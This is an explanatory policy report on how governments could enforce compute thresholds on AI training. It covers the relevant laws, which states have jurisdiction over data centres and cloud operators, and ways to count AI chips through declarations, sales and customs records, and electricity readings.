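# Enforcing rules on AI compute: how hardware location and capacity audits matter

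## What is a compute rule, and what does enforcing one require?

A compute rule is a legal rule on artificial intelligence (AI) that imposes duties above a stated amount of computation. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer normally takes on extra duties once the training of a general-purpose model has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). "Compute" means both the amount of calculation and the hardware that supplies it. To enforce such a rule, a government has to know where the hardware is, who runs it, and whether anyone can check what it is doing.

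### Chips, clusters, data centres and the cloud

The machines are AI chips, processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images and AI researchers took up for training around 2010 to 2012. The common reference point is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts its peak rate close to 10^15 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Analysts measure the total computation a job used in FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Companies own many types of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the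 number of H100s with the same computing power.

One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers wire thousands of chips together into a cluster that works as a single system. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and by July 2024 Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of 100,000 in Memphis. Clusters sit in data centres, which are industrial buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

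Most AI developers rent all of this through the cloud, sending instructions over a network to chips in someone else's building. The operator is the company that runs the data centre or sells access to the chips. Three operators (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market outside China when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A single training run can therefore involve a developer in one country, an operator headquartered in another (the operator's home state) and chips in a third (the host state).

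The same chips are also used for both training and inference, so a busy data centre might be doing either. Training builds a model in one very large computation. Inference runs the finished model for its users in many small computations, and it takes up most AI compute overall.

### Why governments regulate through hardware

The standard case for using compute to govern AI comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, whose 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit earlier work, notably a 2018 essay by Tim Hwang, but later writers build on their version. An AI model is made from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute comes from chips, which are physical objects.

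Four properties follow from that or accompany it. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, as a last resort by disconnecting the network or the power. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply is also concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that print the finest circuits. These market figures date from 2020 to 2023, and the authors warn that the concentration could change.

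The paper acknowledges that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers rather than AI clusters, so a satellite image of a large building is weak evidence of an AI cluster. Even confirming that a site holds an AI cluster does not show which models its users are training.

Compute is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model could be. Models trained with more compute perform better on average, in a regular pattern known as scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also practical to measure, Erben and colleagues add, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an outsider can check it without seeing the model's design. But it has become a less reliable guide to capability. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute every year, and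 refinements that take little compute can sharpen particular skills after the main training run. In one case that Erben and colleagues work through, refining a large open model took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of what the original training had used. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues conclude in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a verdict on the model. That seems right. A filter doesn't need the compute figure to predict danger as accurately, but it needs enforcement just as much, because it is useless if developers can evade it.

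### Training thresholds and capacity thresholds

Lawmakers can set two kinds of compute threshold. A training threshold applies to the FLOP used to train one model, and a capacity threshold applies to the size of a cluster, measured in FLOP/s or chips. Pistillo and colleagues compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By the same analogy, a capacity threshold applies to the car's top speed, even if no one has driven it.

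To apply a capacity threshold, an authority has to count chips and check how their owner has connected them, while for a training threshold it needs to know what somebody did with the chips over weeks or months.

| Rule | Kind of threshold | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
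| California, SB 53 | Training | 10^26 operations | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Training | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued 30 October 2023, revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Capacity | 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, with fast networking | As above |

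Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed and President Trump revoked, was the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It obliged companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety tests. It also obliged owners of very large clusters to report where these stood and how much computing power each one had. California's legislature passed a bill with a 10^26 threshold in 2024, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed; SB 53 came a year later. With the order gone, every threshold in the table that is now in force or on its way is a training threshold, the kind that needs more evidence. (Some draft treaties on AI would set thresholds too.)

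The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass this threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. It may contest the classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold.

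The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change the compute threshold in Article 51. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to read it as a general pause. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the amended text, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission can change this figure by a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had not promised to change it.

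Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, mainly because a regulator can properly examine only a limited number of models. They cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in the week before its powers began. The Omnibus promises the EU's AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure, but doesn't set an amount.

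### From chips to operations

One formula connects the two kinds of threshold. Erben and colleagues give it as the hardware-based way of estimating training compute:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak rate per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × training time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the work achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%.

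A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation, does 4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs ten times as long, about 290 days. The 10,000 chips would need 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. The number format matters as well, since a chip typically does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Any figure for a real training run is therefore an estimate.

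The American order's capacity threshold covered clusters that could train a reportable model within a month. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it reaches the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in the same 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have had to be reported, but it could still have reached 10^26 in about 290 days.

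Solving the formula for the number of chips gives the smallest cluster that an enforcer has to worry about. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that any will exceed a year. Roughly 800 H100s running at 40% utilisation reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use, 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, those 800 need about one megawatt, far below the tens of megawatts that the argument from detectability assumes. At 10^26 FLOP, the minimum rises to about 8,000 chips and ten megawatts. A higher threshold would therefore leave fewer models to examine and make a hidden cluster easier to find, though people debating the EU figure tend to overlook the second advantage. The drawback is that more models of real ability would fall below the threshold as algorithms improve. Newer, faster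 chips also lower all these minimums.

### What enforcement needs

An authority can enforce a compute rule against someone unwilling to follow it only if four conditions are met. The authority must know that the hardware exists. It must be able to measure what users do with the hardware. It must have jurisdiction over a party that controls the hardware, whether the developer, the operator or the owner of the building. That party must be able to stop the computation in time, for instance by cutting the power or closing a cloud account. In this report, a cut-off means any such act.

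A government can use a capacity check to assess how much AI hardware its territory holds and what its authorities can measure, inspect and stop. The measuring relies largely on compute accounting, which compares what the hardware could have computed with the uses that its operators and customers have declared and an auditor has verified.

The EU has strong legal authority but is weaker on the other requirements for enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers apply to any company that wants European customers, wherever its chips are. But they act on the company and its product, so a data centre on another continent can keep running while the case proceeds. The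 EU's ability to measure compute use is weaker still. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities obtain usage data from cloud operators.

Suppose a government forbids training above 10^25 FLOP without a permit, and a developer rents the 10,000 H100s from the calculation above. If no one has reported the chips, the developer can start and finish the run without the government noticing. If the government knows about the cluster but has no usage records, it still cannot apply the rule, because it cannot tell from outside the building whether a run lasted 26 days, which is under the threshold, or 32 days, which is over it. Even with good records, the government has no one it can compel if the chips are abroad, the operator is a foreign company and the developer has no office or customers in the country. If it can compel the operator, its order must take effect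 before day 29. After that, the developer has a finished model, and anyone with a copy of the file can duplicate it and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips.

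## Which governments have authority over a data centre?

Several governments can have a legal interest in the same training run. Suppose a French developer rents 10,000 H100s from an American cloud company, the chips are in Malaysia, and the developer sells access to the finished model in India. Malaysia, the United States, France and India could each argue that its law applies. Each claim would be based on different facts, and some would be much easier to act on than others.

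### Grounds for a claim

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to apply its law to a person, place or event. International law recognises a few grounds for it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a standard American reference work.

Malaysia has the simplest claim to authority, because the chips are in its territory. Under the territorial principle, a state governs what happens within its borders, whoever owns the equipment. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) calls this the most enforceable form of jurisdiction and notes that every state has it, large or small.

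The United States and France would rely on nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, so the United States has a claim to authority over the cloud company and France over the developer. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) explains two existing laws that apply to cloud companies abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Richardson and colleagues trace such laws partly to the protective principle, which covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security. But both laws are about information, so a government that wanted its operators to report or refuse training runs in other countries would probably need another law.

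India's argument relies on the principle that a state may claim authority over conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects on its territory. The EU relies on a similar principle when it applies the AI Act to any company that wants European customers. The argument's weakness is that a model has few effects in a country before people there can use it, and by then the training is over.

The United States can also claim authority based on the chips in a data centre. American export rules cover chips shipped from the US and, under the foreign direct product rules, can also cover goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence before it goes to a buyer in a third country. This claim doesn't fit easily with the older principles, which rely on a link to a place or a person rather than an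 object. But it has a wide reach. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project abroad for which they had information on the GPUs.

### From a claim to control

Lawyers distinguish the authority to make a rule from the authority to enforce it. A state may make rules for conduct abroad, but its police cannot enter a foreign building without the host state's consent. According to Richardson and colleagues, a state's ability to turn a claim of authority into control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

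In the example, Malaysia can send inspectors to the building. The United States cannot, but its courts have authority over the cloud company's management and much of its property. France has the same authority over the developer. India can do little except close its market.

Control over chip supply is strongest before delivery. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no large cloud company renting out H100s, H800s or A800s in China. Nvidia had introduced the last two to get around the American restrictions. The controls seem to have worked on companies that advertise their hardware and need Nvidia's goodwill. They worked less well elsewhere. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's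 AI compute.

Even within its own borders, a government can have legal authority over a system it does not control. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes how the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple contested the demand, the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone, and no court settled whether the government could compel the company. The paper predicts similar resistance if regulators demand access to monitoring functions on AI chips. Huynh gives a newer example from India, whose government in February 2026 required large platforms to detect unlawful material automatically. Meta ran the detection system for Instagram, and in July the BBC reported that the platform had allegedly run paid advertisements leading to child sexual abuse material.

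### Counting cloud regions

A government can apply the territorial principle to AI only if there is AI hardware on its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues were the first to try to map where this hardware is in the public cloud, meaning computing that any customer can rent. They searched the websites and customer interfaces of the US companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region (a group of connected data centres in one area that a customer selects when renting machines) and recorded which of five Nvidia chip types each region offered. They also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies.

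They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27, the United States had 22 and other countries had the remaining 52. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful chip for training. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the best GPU available in public cloud data centres there. Seventeen countries, the "Compute North", hosted the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, and could in principle require an audit before a training run starts. Thirteen, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is adequate for inference but slow for training. They could decide which finished models run locally but had little say over how developers make them. The remaining countries, including all the world's poorer ones, had no public cloud GPUs and form the "Compute Desert".

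The researchers could see only the type of chip in each region, not the number, so the grouping treats a region with a few dozen GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands. That is how China comes out ahead of the United States. The cloud companies treat quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten interviewees would or could give a figure, though they generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, the private clusters of companies such as Meta, and government machines. It places Finland in the Desert, although the country hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

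The same researchers repeated the exercise with nine companies, adding Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) puts the nine companies' share of the global market at about 70%. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators (AI chips), in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27.

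The two counts are not reliable evidence of a trend. China's total fell by five. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023, but the follow-up found public AI compute in only one South American country, Brazil. Providers may have retired old chips, or the researchers may have classified the hardware differently.

The follow-up is more useful for its definition of "compute sovereignty", a term that governments use loosely for control over AI hardware. Hawkins and colleagues divide it into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country's companies supply the chips. These levels correspond closely to the territorial, nationality and supply-chain arguments above. A country can do well on one level and badly on another. If sovereignty requires both data centres on a country's soil and domestic companies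 to run them, only the United States, China and a handful of European states qualify. The sample makes that result partly inevitable, because all nine companies in it are American, Chinese or European. It leaves out Korean and Indian cloud companies, for example, and the researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter in their home markets. Most countries depend on the United States for chips, since Nvidia supplies the majority of them.

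### Counting chips and electricity

Estimates based on computing power or electricity give a very different picture from a count of regions.

| What the researchers counted | Date | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with GPUs (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | October 2023 | 22% | 27% |
| Cloud regions with AI accelerators (Hawkins and colleagues) | 2025 | 20% | 17% |
| Performance of GPU clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
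| Power capacity of AI data centres (Xie and colleagues) | 2030, from published plans | 73% | 5% |

Epoch AI lists large AI clusters, estimates each one's computing power, and totals the estimates by country. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) had to locate AI hardware to estimate greenhouse gas emissions in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from public records and used signs such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling to identify those built for AI. For 2024, they estimate that these came to a total of 13.8 gigawatts worldwide, 67% of it in the United States.

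China's 5% share in Xie and colleagues' figures for 2030 is probably too low. Their inventory depends on public evidence, which is thin for all countries. Only 181 of 451 candidate records had clear site-level proof of AI use, and sites without it were left unresolved, not ruled out. Richardson and colleagues, who also used public sources, warn that some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects and that the gaps are worst for China. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's stock, the total is about two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about 12%, though the two estimates may not refer to the same date.

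The American share is more certain, and it doesn't seem to be shrinking. In 2024 Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggested two explanations for it besides export controls. New chips might reach the United States first and spread later. Or large clusters might stay where the first ones were, because developers elsewhere can send their training work there at little cost. Published plans would raise the American share from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, which favours the second explanation.

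So the United States could apply a compute rule to most of the world's AI hardware on territorial grounds alone. The remaining quarter of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents is still more than four million, enough for about 400 clusters that could each perform 10^25 FLOP in a month.

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 71% includes their chips in every country, so it measures how much compute the United States can claim authority over through these companies under the nationality principle. It overlaps heavily with the territorial share.

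### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Richardson and colleagues studied hardware outside US territory. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find sources and checking each entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment of $360 billion. For each project they tried to identify the operator and its home state.

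American companies ran 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies ran 27%, with 56% of the investment. Chinese companies, including their data centres inside China, ran 8% of all projects, with 5% of the investment. The researchers could not identify any operator for 53% of projects, with 36% of the investment.

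The gap between 18% and 48% means that American companies tend to run the expensive projects. Richardson and colleagues go further and treat investment as a proxy for compute, because hardly any project publishes its chip count. They take an industry estimate that 54% of world computing capacity is in the United States, add 48% of the remaining 46%, and conclude that Washington could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the total:

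0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

They call this a rough first estimate. It counts every project without a known operator as non-American. If American companies ran all of them, the American share abroad would be 84% instead of 48%, and the total would be about 93%. Including the Chinese projects missing from the data would lower the estimate. The 54% is also an estimate for large data centres in general, whereas Epoch AI's figure for AI clusters is about 75%.

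Investment is a weak proxy for AI compute. A budget may pay for land, buildings, power lines and labour as well as chips, and prices differ from country to country. Large buyers also get discounts. A billion dollars of storage servers provides almost no AI compute. Announced sums do not always cover the same things. Epoch AI's list includes a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus in Saudi Arabia and a South Korean plan for 3 gigawatts at up to $35 billion. The Korean project costs up to three and a half times as much per gigawatt, probably because the two sums pay for different parts of the work. Some projects are never built, and 12% of the 775 had reported delays, cancellations or other serious trouble.

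Foreign companies appear to run a large part of the hardware that governments outside the United States regard as their own. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the investment. Even if they ran every project whose operator is unknown, their share would stay below half.

### Does hosting the hardware give control?

The United Arab Emirates had no public cloud region with GPUs in the 2023 census. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and operate with several American companies. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus, planned for 2030, will have the computing power of 20 million H100s, which is more than the world's current stock in Stanford's count.

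Hosting a large share of AI compute would give the Emirates only partial power to enforce rules on it. They could keep the machines from running, since they control the site and its electricity. Applying a training threshold would be harder, because whoever runs the computing service holds the usage records. If that is an American company, the US government could forbid it to hand them over, and the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. Seizing the chips would not solve this, and it would put at risk the next delivery, which requires US permission.

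The United States would have the opposite problem. It could demand records from its companies or order them to drop a customer without entering the building, but it would need the Emirates' agreement to inspect the site or count the chips. Little could happen on the campus without the two governments' knowledge if they cooperated, but if they disagreed, each could obstruct the other far more easily than it could enforce its own rules.

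Malaysia has chosen to host companies from rival states, and both Amazon and Alibaba run data centres there. Huynh describes this as a hedge, since neither Washington nor Beijing can then threaten to cut off everything, but it also means that both American and Chinese law reach into the country. If the French developer from the earlier example moved its training run to Alibaba, the run would still use hardware in Malaysia, but the United States would lose its claim on the operator and have only its export rules left. China would gain a claim on the new operator, and only Malaysia would have authority over both sites.

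Richardson and colleagues think operators may be the United States' most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad after export controls. They expect that it would probably have to negotiate its claims of authority over them with host states, as it did over access to data after the CLOUD Act. This is a serious condition because allies already suspect American motives. Bernabei and colleagues quote a complaint by France's AI Commission that President Biden's order on AI would reinforce American dominance. When a home state uses its companies to enforce rules abroad, it also gives those companies' customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The American companies have responded with "sovereign" products that give the customer more local control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure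 and data, but often rearrange the dependence on foreign suppliers rather than remove it.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The EU is trying to get more of its cloud computing both located in Europe and owned by European companies. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to address what it sees as too little data-centre capacity in Europe and too much dependence on foreign cloud companies. According to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of European providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission objects that foreign laws can force these companies to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their service.

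The proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years by making data centres simpler to build. More hardware would then be under the territorial authority of EU states, but that would not change who operates it.

Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises a scale for ownership with four levels of assurance. Level 1 requires infrastructure located in the EU. Level 2 requires the provider to demonstrate independence from third countries, and level 3 adds criteria for EU ownership, control and personnel. Level 4 requires full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no interference from a third country. The scale runs roughly from territory through ownership to supply, the same order as Hawkins and colleagues' levels. It is hard to see how an AI service running on Nvidia chips could meet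 a strict reading of level 4.

Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* explains that member states would have to assess which level each public-sector use needs, and that a cloud service would need that level to be eligible. Huynh expects higher costs and some gaps in capability in the near term. He also expects American and Chinese companies to keep dominating the less sensitive part of the market, because Europe has no credible alternative at that scale.

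The proposal was still going through the ordinary legislative procedure when Simmons & Simmons published their *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* on 3 August 2026. Its assurance levels govern what public bodies may use and do not restrict who may train a large model. A private developer could still rent an American company's chips in Frankfurt for a run above 10^25 FLOP. Germany would have territorial authority over the building, and the United States would keep its claim to jurisdiction over the operator.

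## How can an authority tell how much AI hardware a territory holds?

Germany's authority over a data centre in Frankfurt is of little use until its officials know how many AI chips, if any, the building holds. In *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, found that no country had sufficient data on its AI compute and that there was no standard measure for comparing countries. The OECD urged governments to measure AI hardware separately from ordinary computers.

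A capacity check starts with a count of the AI hardware in a territory, and the available methods depend on who is counting. A government can order companies on its own soil to report their hardware, and it can send inspectors. A foreign government that wants to confirm the count needs the host state's consent for most of this. Without consent, it has to rely on trade data, satellite images and informants.

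| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Does it need the host state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' declarations | Whatever the law asks for | Silent or dishonest operators | Yes, except that a home state can question its own companies |
| Chip sales records | Deliveries by maker and buyer | Where the buyer installs or resells the chips | No |
| Customs records | Declared shipments | Smuggling and domestic production | Not for the exporting country's own records |
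| Electricity records | A site's power draw | What the power runs, and private generators | Yes, through the utility |
| Planning permits | Planned buildings and equipment | Which chips arrive, and often the real owner | Only if the records are not public |
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites | No |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know | Sites with few or loyal staff | No, but legal protection at home depends on the host state |
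| Counting on site | Number and type of chips | Sites that nobody has found | Yes |

### What operators have to declare

The EU already has a reporting system that could be extended to count AI chips. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, a data centre must report every year if its computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts, excluding cooling. *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), lists what operators must supply. The list includes the site's location, owner, operator and floor area, its total energy use, the energy its computers use, and its server and storage capacity, but not the number of AI chips.

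The existing 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is low enough to cover almost any building with an H100 cluster that could pass the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a year. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server, at which 500 kilowatts can run about 390 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need two years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

These rules have serious gaps, though. Data centres that work only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Many others are colocation sites, where customers install their own machines in rented space and the operator may not know what those machines are. EUDCA points out that these operators may set up an internal system to collect data from customers, but that customers are not obliged to cooperate. The rules on server capacity cover only equipment installed since June 2024. Each member state decides its own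 penalties, and a state that has not put the directive into national law probably has none. The EU regulation that sets out the details also makes each site's figures confidential, so another government could not easily check them.

Member states may add their own questions. Germany, which already has an earlier deadline and its own size threshold, could therefore ask for the number and type of AI chips without waiting for a new EU law. Inspectors would still need to check the answers, but they would have specific claims to test.

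President Biden's revoked order came closer to counting AI hardware, but it covered only clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, which are hard to hide anyway. The EU scheme covers far smaller sites, but it measures power and general server capacity. The OECD's blueprint offers advice on measurement and does not include inspections.

### Following the chips from the factory

Chip makers disclose enough about their revenue for outsiders to estimate how much hardware exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. The researchers infer how many chips each company delivered from its revenue, its public statements and analysts' reports. They convert these counts to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations with the H100's. Most of their 90% confidence intervals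 span a factor of about two.

For *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI then assigns the chips to buyers, using chipmakers' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on these figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce a treaty on AI hardware. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. About 1.1 million of the rest had gone to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "chips", but they are probably counting H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives almost the same total, 20 million, in that unit. If chips start work about three months after their sale, as that page assumes, only 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025.

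An authority can't tell where chips are from the buyer's name. Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of large AI data centres, but when Koopmanschap and Barten used it, the sites listed held only 15% of the 20.2 million. Researchers working from public sources therefore knew who had bought most of the world's AI chips, but not which data centres held them.

By November 2026 Epoch AI's catalogue had grown to 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The largest sites hold roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that density all 96 sites would hold about 15 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, which would take the world's stock from 20 million H100-equivalents to about 50 million. By this rough estimate, the catalogue now covers about 30% of the world's stock.

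Customs records are more useful for estimating how much AI hardware a country holds than how much a particular building holds. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates, based on customs data and domestic production figures, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Customs data alone are crude because, as World Trade Atlas explains, international product codes do not separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers. To count AI chips, an official has to combine customs data with prices, manufacturers' records or the text of individual declarations.

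None of this detects a chip that a buyer quietly resells. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures, and its separate estimate of smuggling relies mainly on indictments and journalism. Estimates for China therefore vary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use through the cloud, so it measures China's access to compute and overstates how much is in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

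Sales figures limit how much hardware an owner could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that. The limit is not reassuring, because a million H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 operations in seven hours.

### Reading the electricity meter

AI chips draw a lot of power day and night. Most commercial buildings use far less at night, so a high, flat load in a utility's records is a reason to look more closely. It is not proof, because aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

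Once inspectors know that a site holds AI chips, they can check the operator's declaration against the site's electricity meter. Suppose an operator declares 6,000 H100s but the site draws a steady 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. By that rule, the declaration omits about 4,000 chips.

The rule is too simple for an accusation. An eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. Cooling and other building equipment come on top. Epoch AI puts this overhead at 20–50% of IT power, and its 96 sites average about 30%. The chips may also be partly idle, in which case it takes more of them to reach the same reading. An inspector can put all this into one formula:

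number of chips = average site draw (kW) ÷ (peak draw per chip × overhead factor × load factor)

The load factor is the average power draw as a share of the maximum. According to Epoch AI, it is typically 60–80% because of idle time and maintenance.

| Assumptions for a site drawing 10 megawatts | H100s implied | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW per chip, nothing else | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 1.275 kW per chip, no cooling, full load | 7,800 | 1,800 |
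| 1.275 kW per chip, 30% overhead, full load | 6,000 | none |
| 1.275 kW per chip, 30% overhead, 70% load | 8,600 | 2,600 |

The declared chips could account for all the electricity used if they run at full load with ordinary cooling. If they are idle as often as chips usually are elsewhere, the reading would suggest that there are undeclared chips. A steady reading makes full load more plausible, but the inspector would need the operator's activity records to be sure. A separate meter for the computers would show how much electricity they use without cooling. The EU's reporting scheme already includes that figure, though only as a yearly total. The estimate of undeclared chips would also be lower if the building houses storage or ordinary servers.

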